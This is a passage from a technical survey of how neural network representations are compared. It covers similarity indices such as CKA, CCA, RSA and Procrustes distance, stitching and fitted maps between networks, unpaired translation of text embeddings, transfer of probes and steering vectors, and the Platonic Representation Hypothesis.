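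- On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, functional scores were almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes.
- As the representational score approached 1, the probability that stitching kept over 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational scores kept that much accuracy too.

They also compared their representational score, which uses orthogonal maps with rescaling, with three standard similarity indices. CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs, RSA compares the rank order of distances between inputs, and SVCCA applies canonical correlation analysis after discarding minor directions. The relationship between the score and each index had an R² of 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. They suggest that SVCCA fits less well because it discards information spread over many directions. If CKA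 and RSA track what orthogonal maps with rescaling can recover, two representations can have low CKA and RSA values and still be losslessly equivalent, as the XOR codes show.

This last comparison used only fully connected networks, which supplied 2,205 of the layer pairs. All the models were supervised image classifiers, and the study did not compare fully connected networks with convolutional ones. It included no transformers, so the correlations may not hold for language models. The scores also depend on how well each map is trained.

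### Equal and unequal scores in two networks

Suppose the best possible linear probe for some property has a lower log loss on one network than on another, over the same distribution of inputs. Then no invertible affine map relates the two representations. They can still be losslessly equivalent, as the two XOR codes are. Language models that meet the injectivity theorem's conditions almost surely have losslessly equivalent representations, regardless of how the probes' losses compare.

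If the best possible probe of any kind had a lower log loss on one network's representations than on the other's, the two could not be mapped onto each other without losing information. But researchers can only train particular kinds of probe on limited data, and the negative gains for BERT show that even deep probes can miss information that the representations must contain. Two trained probes can therefore have different log losses even when both networks' representations contain the same amount of information about the property.

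Equal probe scores don't show that two networks hold the same information. In the majority example, the best probes for the label have the same accuracy and log loss on both networks, even though the two networks' activations are statistically independent. If both probes score 100%, the property is a function of each representation, so both networks preserve that distinction. The scores give no information about other distinctions. If the scores are high but not perfect, Fano's inequality limits how much information about the property each representation can be missing.

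Two networks are losslessly equivalent if linear probes do equally well on both for every possible target. Those targets include each network's own activations, as in Kinney and Atwal's theorem about mutual information, so each network's activations must be an affine function of the other's.

No list of grammatical or factual properties covers every target a probe could be trained to predict. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several standard similarity indices can be interpreted as measuring how well the best linear readouts from two networks agree, averaged over a distribution of targets. This average can be high even when the readouts disagree on a few targets. A direct test is to use linear regression to predict each network's activations from the other's. If both regressions have zero error, every linear readout of one network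 is also available from the other, because a linear readout of a layer is a weighted sum of its units plus a constant.

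## What CKA and other similarity indices measure

Two linear regressions, one in each direction, directly test whether two layers are linearly equivalent. Many published comparisons instead report a similarity index, a single score computed from both networks' activations on the same inputs. The standard indices differ in which transformations of the activations leave the score unchanged, and none is unaffected by every invertible transformation.

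### How the indices work

Let X be a table of one network's activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column per unit, and let Y be the table for another network on the same inputs. Subtracting each column's mean removes the effect of adding the same vector to every row.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the networks' tables of similarities between inputs. In its linear form, the similarity between two inputs is the dot product of their activation vectors, so the tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables when each is treated as a vector of n² numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks and gave an equivalent formula in terms of units:

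CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. The score is 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other, and its maximum is 1.

Four other indices are common:

| Index | What it compares | Changes it ignores |
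|---|---|---|
| CCA | Pairs of linear readouts, one from each network, chosen to correlate as strongly as possible | All invertible affine maps |
| SVCCA | The same, using only the directions in which each network's activations vary most | Invertible affine maps that don't alter which directions it keeps |
| RSA | Distances between every pair of different inputs, by correlating the two networks' lists of distances | Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, if the distances are Euclidean |
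| Procrustes distance | The activations themselves, after the best rotation or reflection of one network's table | The same, if both tables are first scaled to the same overall size |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between every pair of inputs, including each input with itself | The same |

The score for canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is usually the mean canonical correlation. When both tables have been centred and scaled to a norm of 1, the squared Procrustes distance lies between 0 and 2, where 0 means a perfect match. If the layers have different widths, the narrower table can be padded with columns of zeros.

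RSA and CKA are closely related. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, point out that RSA compares the same quantities as CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances and subtracts the row and column means from each distance table. Standard RSA doesn't subtract these means and can give very different scores.

### Why CKA does not ignore every linear map

Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against similarity indices that ignore all invertible linear maps. Such an index seems natural because the next layer can compensate for any of these maps.

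"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" first argues that an index unaffected by invertible linear transformations fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose X and Y are two layers' activations, each with n linearly independent rows (one per input) and p columns (one per unit), where p is at least n. Add p − n rows to each so that they become invertible square matrices, X⁺ and Y⁺. Then A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is invertible, and XA = Y. Since the index gives X and XA the same score against any third network, it must also give X and Y the same score, even if X comes from a trained network and Y consists of random numbers.

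Some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the whole training set, so the problem can be unavoidable. But for a language model layer with 4,096 units, a researcher can avoid it by running 100,000 prompts.

The second argument applies at any sample size. Gradient descent learns faster from directions in which its inputs vary more. Suppose a linear regression has two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.01, and the step size is 0.5. Each step multiplies the error in the first weight by 0.5 and the error in the second by 0.995. After ten steps, 0.1% of the first error and 95% of the second remain. Multiplying the second input by 10 would make both weights converge equally fast, although this adds no information. But rotating the inputs doesn't affect how fast the error falls on average if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction.

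Kornblith and colleagues proposed that a similarity index should ignore rotations and uniform scaling, but not other linear maps. They observed that networks trained from different random starting points had similar large principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. An index that ignores all linear maps can't distinguish networks that agree only on the large components from networks that agree only on the small ones. In their experiments, CKA could match corresponding layers of separately trained networks, while the CCA-based indices could not.

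This second argument is about how easily a later layer could learn from the activations. It is a good reason to measure scale, but it also means CKA was not designed to measure whether two layers contain the same information.

### Low scores between equivalent layers

The following examples show how far the indices can depart from lossless equivalence. Let a, b and c be independent bits, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. XOR is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and −1 otherwise. The CCA column gives the mean correlation over the directions in which the layers vary. RSA uses squared distances, and the last column gives the squared Procrustes distance.

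| Layers | Losslessly equivalent? | CCA | CKA | RSA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) and (a+b, a−b) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, b) and (a+b, b) | Yes | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Ten copies of a and one of b; one copy of a and ten of b | Yes | 1 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 0.85 |
| (a, b) and (a, a XOR b) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (a, b, c) and (a XOR b, b XOR c, a XOR b XOR c) | Yes | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 2 |
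| (10a, b) and (10a, c) | No | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

The example with copies comes from Yamins and Nayebi. With M copies instead of ten, the first layer's table of similarities is M·aaᵀ + bbᵀ and the second's is aaᵀ + M·bbᵀ, where a and b now stand for the lists of values over all inputs. The tables aaᵀ and bbᵀ have the same length and are at right angles to each other, so

CKA = (M·1 + 1·M)/(M² + 1) = 2M/(M² + 1).

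Linear CKA can be low even when an invertible linear map takes one layer to the other. Suppose two layers encode the same two uncorrelated features, A and B, which have equal variance. The first layer has M neurons that each copy A and one that copies B, while the second has one neuron for A and M for B. The linear CKA between the layers is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. Yet both networks can produce exactly the same outputs if they divide each feature's outgoing weight among its copies.

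The layers (√10·a, b) and (a, √10·b) contain no copies, but they have the same two similarity tables as the layers in the example with copies, and therefore the same scores. A ReLU layer allows this kind of rescaling, so two networks that compute the same function with the same number of units can have a CKA of 0.20.

Yamins and Nayebi propose a correction for networks whose units can be matched. It keeps one copy of each distinct unit and scales it to a standard length before computing CKA. The corrected score for the example with copies is 1. They prove that the score is also 1 for any two networks that meet the conditions of their weak–strong theorem and have only units that the task requires.

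Nonlinear re-encodings can lower the score further. In the three-bit example, XORing the second and third units recovers a, XORing the first and third recovers c, and XORing all three recovers b. The layers are losslessly equivalent, but every unit in one layer is uncorrelated with every unit in the other, so CKA and CCA are both 0.

Even a mild distortion can lower CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA can change when a strictly increasing function transforms all the distances between inputs, although such a function preserves their order. The function must also keep zero distances at zero, since every input is at distance zero from itself, so the two representations partition the inputs in the same way.

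### High scores between inequivalent layers

In the last example in the table, each layer lacks one of the other's two bits, yet CKA is 0.9999. The reason is clear when CKA is written in terms of principal components, as in Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance of the first network's i-th component, and uᵢ is the vector of that component's values over the inputs, scaled to unit length. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for the second network. CCA's mean squared correlation uses the same overlaps (uᵢ·vⱼ)² but weights them equally. In the example, the shared component has a variance of 100 and the unshared ones have a variance of 1, so the shared one counts 10,000 times as much in CKA.

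Rare distinctions have low variance unless the network codes them with large activations. A unit that is 1 for one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a unit that is 1 half the time. Because CKA depends on squared variance, the common distinction counts more than 60,000 times as much, although its entropy is only about 90 times as large.

When Nguyen and colleagues compared all pairs of layers within a very wide or very deep trained image classifier, CKA was high across a large block of consecutive layers. In these layers, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance, and the network passed it on from layer to layer. Removing that component nearly eliminated the block. The high scores therefore mainly reflected one shared direction and gave little information about the rest of the activations.

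RSA can miss lost information even when its score is 1. Suppose there are four inputs (a, b). One layer contains only a, and another contains a and four extra units, one per input, each equal to 1 for its own input and 0 for the others. The extra units add 2 to the squared distance between any two different inputs. Adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so RSA is 1, although the second layer determines b and the first has no information about it. CKA is 0.96 because it also compares each input with itself.

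A linear CKA of exactly 1 guarantees that the two representations can be mapped onto each other without losing information on the inputs compared. Their tables of dot products are then proportional, so the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection and a uniform scaling.

Yamins and Nayebi prove an approximate version, in which a CKA of c guarantees that some rotation with scaling predicts the second layer well. If the second layer is at least as wide as the first, their bound implies that

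share of variance left unexplained ≤ √(2r(1 − c)/D),

where r is at most the total number of units in the two layers, and D is the participation ratio, (Σμⱼ)²/Σμⱼ². The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. For two layers of 1,000 units with a participation ratio of 10, guaranteeing that the map explains 90% of the variance requires a CKA of about 0.99997. At 0.99, the bound gives no guarantee. There is also no reverse guarantee, as the example with copies shows.

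Even a map that explains 99% of the variance may leave out something important. In the table's last example, the shared bit explains 99% of each layer's variance, but each layer also has a bit that the other lacks.

### Tests of sensitivity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity indices detect changes that matter and ignore changes that don't. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of the language model BERT one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the index showed a larger difference than it showed between two networks trained from different random starting points. They also trained linear probes on the remaining components to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

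| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point, down from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the first network's activations. It was the most sensitive index in this test but did badly in another, in which Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models that differed only in their random starting points. Its similarity score for the two models' seventh layers was lower than its score for the seventh layer and any other layer within the same model. CKA did better, and the Procrustes distance fell between the two.

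They then built a larger benchmark to measure how well each index tracked differences in probe accuracy and in performance on unfamiliar data. The Procrustes distance did consistently well. On one set of models, no index predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than chance.

The deletion test measures the loss of information that a linear probe can use. Deleting 97% of 768 components leaves 23, and different inputs will usually still differ in those 23 dimensions. The reduced layer may therefore be losslessly equivalent to the full one on the test inputs, even though the probe's accuracy has fallen by 17 points.

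Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that in many cases they could easily change the CKA value by modifying a network's representations, without substantially changing the network's behaviour.

A single outlier can sharply lower CKA even when all the inputs remain distinct. Suppose two layers have identical activations on 1,000 inputs, with equal variance in 100 directions, so that CKA is 1. As one input's activation vector in the second layer moves further and further from the others, that input comes to dominate the layer's similarity table, and CKA falls to about √100/1000 = 0.01. If the vector moves parallel to a classifier's decision boundary, the input's classification doesn't change.

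*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) examined what a high score requires by adjusting artificial data to maximize their similarity to recordings of brain activity. The data matched the recordings' highest-variance component first. They matched lower-variance components much earlier when optimized for a Procrustes-based score than when optimized for CKA. High scores, especially high CKA scores, did not guarantee that the data encoded task variables the way the recordings did.

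### Scores from limited samples

Too few inputs can also produce a high CKA. If two unrelated layers each have p units with independent, normally distributed activations, their CKA on n inputs is about p/(p + n). For layers of 4,096 units, this is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same inflation for unrelated representations of various widths and sample sizes. It warns against relying on such scores to establish that one language model derives from another.

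Much of the inflation comes from comparing each input with itself, which puts large entries on the diagonals of both tables. A corrected version of CKA removes this contribution. A corrected value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

The correction can't be perfect, because Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA is unbiased, and neither is any estimator of the squared Procrustes distance. They recommend considering the centered kernel distance, which measures the difference between the two similarity tables instead of the angle between them. Its square has an unbiased estimator, with a variance of at most a constant times

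CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂.

Here M is the number of inputs, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of units sampled from the two systems. The number of units matters mainly for brains, where researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs, so images don't require exponentially more samples than simpler stimuli.

A distance of zero means the two systems have the same table of similarities, so the distance could in principle establish equivalence up to a rotation. But Xiong and colleagues note that the usual bootstrap estimates of error are unreliable when the distance is at or near zero, so testing for exact equality requires another method, such as a permutation test. Doubling all of one network's activations also changes the distance.

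### Average agreement between linear readouts

CKA and CCA can also be understood in terms of the linear probes discussed earlier. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* considers a target z, which assigns a number to each input. For each network, it chooses the readout weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term increases with the agreement between the readout Xw and the target z, and the second is a penalty that depends on the matrix G. The best weights are w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n. The paper computes the dot product of the two networks' best readouts and averages it over random targets whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across inputs. It then normalises this average so that identical networks score 1.

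If G is a multiple of the identity, the penalty falls on large weights, and the result is linear CKA. If G is the covariance matrix of the activations, the penalty falls on large readouts instead, and the result is CCA's mean squared correlation. Reading a low-variance feature takes large weights, which CKA penalizes, whereas the scale of a feature doesn't affect CCA.

In the example with copies, the CKA reader recovers mostly a from the first layer and mostly b from the second, so its readouts from the two layers usually disagree. The CCA reader can rescale both features, so its readouts agree for every target.

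The average can be high even when the layers differ on a particular property, because each property is only one direction in an n-dimensional space of targets. The paper gives formulas for the best and worst targets. But if there are more inputs than units, some targets can't be read from one of the layers at all, so the worst-case score is at most zero even for two identical layers.

The paper also relates these readouts to the Procrustes distance. Let E be the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts, and let q be the squared Procrustes distance between the activations, after rescaling them to match the reader's penalty and giving both tables a norm of 1. Then

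q²/R ≤ E ≤ (4q − q²)/R,

where R is at least 2 and measures how many dimensions the difference between the two similarity tables occupies. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts agree on average. The converse depends on R. If q = 1, half its maximum, E lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when R = 2, but between 0.01 and 0.03 when R = 100. Differences spread thinly over many dimensions can make two layers far apart in Procrustes distance while hardly affecting the average readout.

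### Equal functions with different hidden layers

Researchers often take a high similarity score as evidence that two systems process information in the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) tested this inference in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using networks simple enough to analyse completely. Each network computes a hidden layer h = W₁x and an output W₂h, and has the lowest possible squared error on its training data.

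Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all pairs of weight matrices that solve a given task. The solutions include the invertible changes of code described earlier, but also ones where the hidden layer carries input directions that the task doesn't need and the output weights cancel them. This leaves the hidden activations almost unconstrained. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the training items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved the task perfectly.

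Solutions are far more constrained when they minimise either the total squared size of the weights or that of the hidden activations and output weights. In both cases, the training data determine the hidden layer up to a rotation or reflection. Any two solutions of the same kind therefore have the same table of similarities between inputs and a CKA of 1, and their hidden layers can be mapped onto each other without losing information. On the training inputs, the hidden layer and the output are also linear functions of each other, so the hidden layer contains no information that is missing from the output.

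Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among the solutions to a task and compared them along the way. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably if either network was unconstrained. Scores between constrained networks stayed constant, but were below 1 when one network minimised its weights and the other its hidden activations. Linear regression scores depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Unconstrained layers predicted constrained ones well, but not the reverse, because the constrained layers had discarded unneeded input directions.

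Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights leads a network to a constrained solution, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. This is because noise in the weights increases the expected error in proportion to the squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights, if the two noise levels are scaled suitably. Suppose a network must output a and b. With the hidden layer (a, b), the hidden activations contribute 1 + 1 and the output weights 1 + 1, for a total of 4. With (√10·a, b), the total is (10 + 1) + (0.1 + 1) = 12.1. The rescaling that reduced CKA to 0.20 therefore makes each network about three times as sensitive to this noise.

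Similar freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. They also rescaled and duplicated units, and added units with no outgoing weights. These changes left the function exactly the same but made the networks more sensitive to noise in their weights.

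The elephant examples show that such solutions exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. The digit network started from small random weights, and its similarity table reflected the digit classes before the rearrangement. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore make CKA and RSA more consistent between networks than the theory of all possible solutions suggests. A high score would then partly reflect how the networks were trained.

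### What each index can establish

Even the lowest possible score on any of these indices does not show that one layer lacks information that the other has. A perfect score can show more, but only about the inputs compared. CCA and SVCCA are informative only when there are many more inputs than dimensions.

| Index | What a perfect score establishes | What a lower score establishes |
|---|---|---|
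| CCA | Lossless equivalence through an affine map, if both layers vary in the same number of dimensions; otherwise, only that the layer with fewer dimensions is an affine function of the other | No invertible affine map relates the layers |
| SVCCA | The same, but only for the components it keeps | The kept components don't match, though the full layers may still be affinely equivalent |
| RSA with squared Euclidean distances | Not lossless equivalence, since one layer may merge inputs that the other separates | No rotation with uniform scaling relates the layers |
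| Procrustes distance, after scaling | Lossless equivalence through a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling | No such map relates the layers |
| Linear CKA | Lossless equivalence through a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling | No such map relates the layers |

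## Maps fitted between trained networks

Researchers can fit a map from a layer of one trained network to a layer of another. They run the same inputs through both networks, fit the map to the two layers' activations, and measure its error on inputs left out of the fit. Unlike a similarity index, which only scores how similar two layers are, this method produces a way to convert one layer's activations into an estimate of the other's.

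The usual measure is R², but even an R² close to 1 falls well short of losslessness. If a unit's activation and its prediction are jointly normal, the prediction carries

½ log₂(1/(1 − R²))

bits about the activation. This is 1.7 bits when R² is 0.9, 3.3 bits when it is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when it is 0.9999. An activation stored in 16 bits can carry up to 16. The missing bits may be noise that the network never uses, but R² doesn't show whether they are.

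### Stitching

To stitch the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B, researchers freeze both networks' weights and train only the map between them to reduce the errors in B's final output.

Lenc and Vedaldi compared image networks this way in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2015) and found that early convolutional layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used the method again in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). In *mini-vec2vec* (2025), Dar credits both papers with showing that a linear map is often sufficient.

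A successful stitch is weak evidence of equivalence, because the map only has to supply what B's later layers use. Suppose B sorts images into ten equally common classes, and A's layer has ten units, one per class, with the correct one set to 1 and the others to 0. A linear map can send each of these ten vectors to B's average activation for that class. If B's later layers classify the averages correctly, the stitched network makes no errors. But A's layer carries only log₂10, or 3.3, bits about the image. If B's layer keeps 50,000 training images distinct, it carries 15.6 bits about which of them it received, 12.3 more than A's layer.

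*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, in which networks still agreed functionally although their internal representations were misaligned. A successful map from one network to another is also little evidence that a map in the other direction will succeed, as Almudévar and Ortega found with image classifiers.

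A regression that predicts B's activations themselves is a stricter test, since its target includes distinctions that B's output ignores.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) fitted such regressions under conditions that should favour agreement. They trained copies of the image network AlexNet that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training images. To imitate neurons, they replaced ReLU with the smooth function softplus and added noise to its output. They recorded each copy's responses to 10,000 images. For every pair of copies, they fitted a ridge regression in each direction on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest.

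At every layer, the copies' responses were close to linearly related before the softplus. After it, linear regression worked only moderately well in the middle layers, but the next layer's preactivations were again close to linearly related. Thobani and colleagues call this pattern the zippering effect. Yamins and Nayebi try to explain it with their theorem about working backwards through the layers.

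A nonlinear function can lower the R² of a linear regression between two networks' activations without destroying information. For example, suppose network A applies softplus to preactivations z₁ and z₂, while network B applies it to z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Suppose also that z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same variance, which is large enough to make softplus behave almost like ReLU. The best linear regression from A's activations to B's has an R² of about 0.82 for B's first unit and 0.57 for its second. But softplus is invertible, since z = ln(eʸ − 1) recovers the preactivation z from the activation y. With enough digits and no noise, A's activations therefore determine z₁ and z₂, and so B's activations, exactly.

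With ReLU, some of the loss could be real. Suppose two inputs have preactivations (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) in A, which both become (0, 0). In B, the same inputs have preactivations (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), which become (0, 1) and (0, 0). No map from A's activations can recover that difference.

Thobani and colleagues used the zippering effect to design a map that inverts the softplus, applies a fitted linear map, and applies the softplus again. It predicted held-out activations substantially better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did not do substantially better than this map, so a lack of flexibility probably explains little of the remaining error. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, did worst.

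Thobani and colleagues also checked whether each kind of map gave high scores to the same layer in different copies and low scores to different layers. The seven-layer network separated the layers less well than the zippering map, because its extra flexibility also let it predict activations across layers. A sufficiently flexible map makes most pairs of layers look alike, as a lookup table does in the extreme case.

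These results don't show that the mappings preserve all information, even between networks with the same architecture. The reported score is the median R² over the target's units, which can be high even when almost half of those units are unpredictable. The regressions also covered only the units that respond to the centre of the image.

In the same paper, Thobani and colleagues fitted linear maps in both directions between candidate models of vision and human brain scans. Maps from the models to the brain hardly distinguished one model from another, but maps from the brain to the models separated them strongly. Both directions matter because a model with features that the brain lacks may still predict the brain well, but the brain's responses will not predict those extra features.

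### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Fitting a regression requires both networks' activations for the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented vec2vec, a method that learned to translate between two text-embedding models without any shared inputs, using a million different texts for each model. Text-embedding models turn a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors.

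The translator is a neural network that takes vectors from either model into a common code and then out into either model's space. Training pushes it towards four goals:

- A second network, trained to spot fakes, should fail to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and should likewise fail to tell which model a common code came from.
- A vector that goes into the common code and back out into its own space should return unchanged.
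- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back should return unchanged too.
- The dot products between texts should survive translation.

The round trip between models resembles the definition of lossless equivalence, but it can't guarantee a correct translation. A translator would pass the round-trip test even if it swapped the vectors of two unrelated texts on the way out and swapped them again on the way back. When Jha and colleagues removed either the training goal for dot products or the one for the round trip, the accuracy of translation from the model GTE to GTR fell from 91% to zero.

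They tested each translator on held-out texts in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if it was closer to the right text's vector in the target space than to any other. As a baseline, they ran matching algorithms on both models' vectors for the same texts to recover the pairing. The table shows five of the 20 directions and the mean cosine similarity between the translations and the true vectors.

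| From | To | vec2vec: correct | vec2vec: cosine | Baseline: correct | Baseline: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 99% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.70 |
| Granite | GTE | 95% | 0.87 | 0% | 0.85 |
| GTR | E5 | 84% | 0.83 | 0% | 0.83 |
| E5 | GTR | 82% | 0.74 | 0% | 0.70 |
| Stella | GTE | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.87 |

The last row is the least informative because Stella, GTE and E5 all started from the same pretrained network, BERT, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. Between models with different starting networks, untranslated vectors matched about 0% of the time, and vectors translated by vec2vec matched 82–100% of the time.

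High cosines are weak evidence that vec2vec translates embeddings accurately. From GTR to E5, it had the same cosine as a baseline that matched almost no embeddings to their targets. Text embeddings from one model tend to share a large common component, so a prediction close to the average vector has a high cosine with every target.

Performance also depended on the texts and the models. On medical records, translations between models with different starting networks were correct only 1–60% of the time, though most of these translations ranked the right record far above chance. These figures fit poorly with Jha and colleagues' suggestion that vec2vec learns translations that are independent of subject matter. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, was weaker, and its accuracy differed by direction. It was correct 35% of the time from Granite to CLIP and 72%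 from CLIP to Granite.

Training was also unreliable. In a test with a fixed training budget, only 3 of 15 runs between models with different starting networks reached 80% accuracy. The main results come from the best of several runs.

### A linear version

Dar repeated the main experiment with a far simpler method:

1. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters, and pair the two models' clusters so that the similarities between clusters agree as well as possible. Do this 30 times, because single attempts are noisy.
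2. Describe every text by its similarities to the paired cluster centres. Match each vector in one space with the average of the 50 vectors in the other space that have the closest descriptions.
3. Fit a rotation to these matches. Then apply it, match again and refit, averaging the successive rotations.

The resulting linear map picked the right text 96–100% of the time in all 20 directions, including those where vec2vec had done worst. Each run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. Dar used vec2vec's published scores for the comparison and did not rerun it.

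This is good evidence that the translation between these models is nearly linear, but it also shows that a correct match can leave out much of the true vector. Dar subtracted each model's mean vector, which removes the component its vectors share, and the average cosine between translations and true vectors was then only 0.49–0.71. A prediction with cosine c to the true vector leaves a share 1 − c² of that vector's squared length unexplained, even after the best rescaling, so the translations missed roughly 50–76% of the squared length.

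Translated embeddings could still identify the right text because wrong candidates are usually much further away. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Among 8,191 random wrong candidates, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.14. Real embeddings are less evenly spread than this, but a cosine of 0.5 with the right text's embedding leaves a wide margin. Choosing one text out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits of information, which a translation can keep while losing most of the vector. A map fitted on paired texts would probably lose less.

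Translated vectors could still leak information about the original text, even though translation lost part of each vector. Jha and colleagues fed translated vectors to an existing program that reconstructs text from embeddings. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

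Interpretability researchers often want to move a single direction between models, and a map can do this without preserving the whole representation. Suppose a probe applies a weight vector w to network A's activations, and a matrix M maps network B's activations z to A's. The probe's output is then w·Mz, so errors in Mz perpendicular to w have no effect. Sadeghi and Becker successfully transferred detectors for truth and sentiment, which shows that their maps largely preserved those directions, but not that the maps preserved the rest of the representation.

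Steering vectors transfer between networks differently from probes. If a researcher steers A by adding v to its activations, the corresponding change in B is Nv, where N maps A's activations to B's. For example, if A encodes two values as (a, b) and B encodes them as (a+b, b), a probe for a in B has the weights (1, −1), because (a+b) − b = a. But the vector that raises a by 1 in B and leaves b unchanged is (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to B's activations would raise a by 2 and lower b by 1.

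Steering A by v changes the probe's output by w·v. In B, the transferred vector changes the transferred probe's output by w·MNv. The two changes always agree if MN is the identity, meaning that mapping from A to B and back changes nothing. When researchers fit the two maps separately, MN is generally only approximately the identity. The same issue arises for features from sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation using a few features from a large set. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back, so moving a feature requires both maps.

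Maps between small language models from different families have given discouraging results. An informal experiment used linear maps, fitted on 10,000 general texts, to transfer probes between models with 1–3 billion parameters. Between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, a transferred probe for sports news was right 97% of the time, compared with 98.6% for a probe trained directly on the target model. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71% for sports news, 64% for toxicity, and close to the 50% expected from guessing for sentiment.

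The gap was wider for predicting the next token. Within the Llama family, the transferred predictor was right 59% of the time, compared with 63% for one trained on the target. Across families it was right 5% of the time, but the two models' own predictors agreed on only 10% of tokens, which limited what any map could achieve.

The experiment tested transfer between only one pair of families, and the maps may have been poorly fitted. Each unit's prediction had about 2,300 weights, with only about four texts per weight. Maps fitted on the news task's own texts did no better than guessing and worse than maps fitted on general text, which also suggests poor fitting. An exact map almost surely exists under the injectivity theorem's conditions, so the failure is evidence only about simple maps learned from limited data.

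### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Thobani and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Dar all tested their maps in both directions. The reported probe transfer results from the small-model experiment cover only one direction for each pair. Much of the evidence for the broader claim that capable models are converging on one representation involves no fitted map.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. If this is right, simple maps between models should become more accurate over time.

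Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each of n image-caption pairs, it compares the k images closest to the image in the vision model with the k captions closest to the caption in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs. If a pair's ten nearest images and ten nearest captions have two pairs in common, the score for that pair is 0.2. Unrelated representations have an average score of k/(n − 1).

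Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, with k = 10, so the chance level was about 0.01. Stronger language models scored higher against the vision model DINOv2, but the scores were modest. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, they got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

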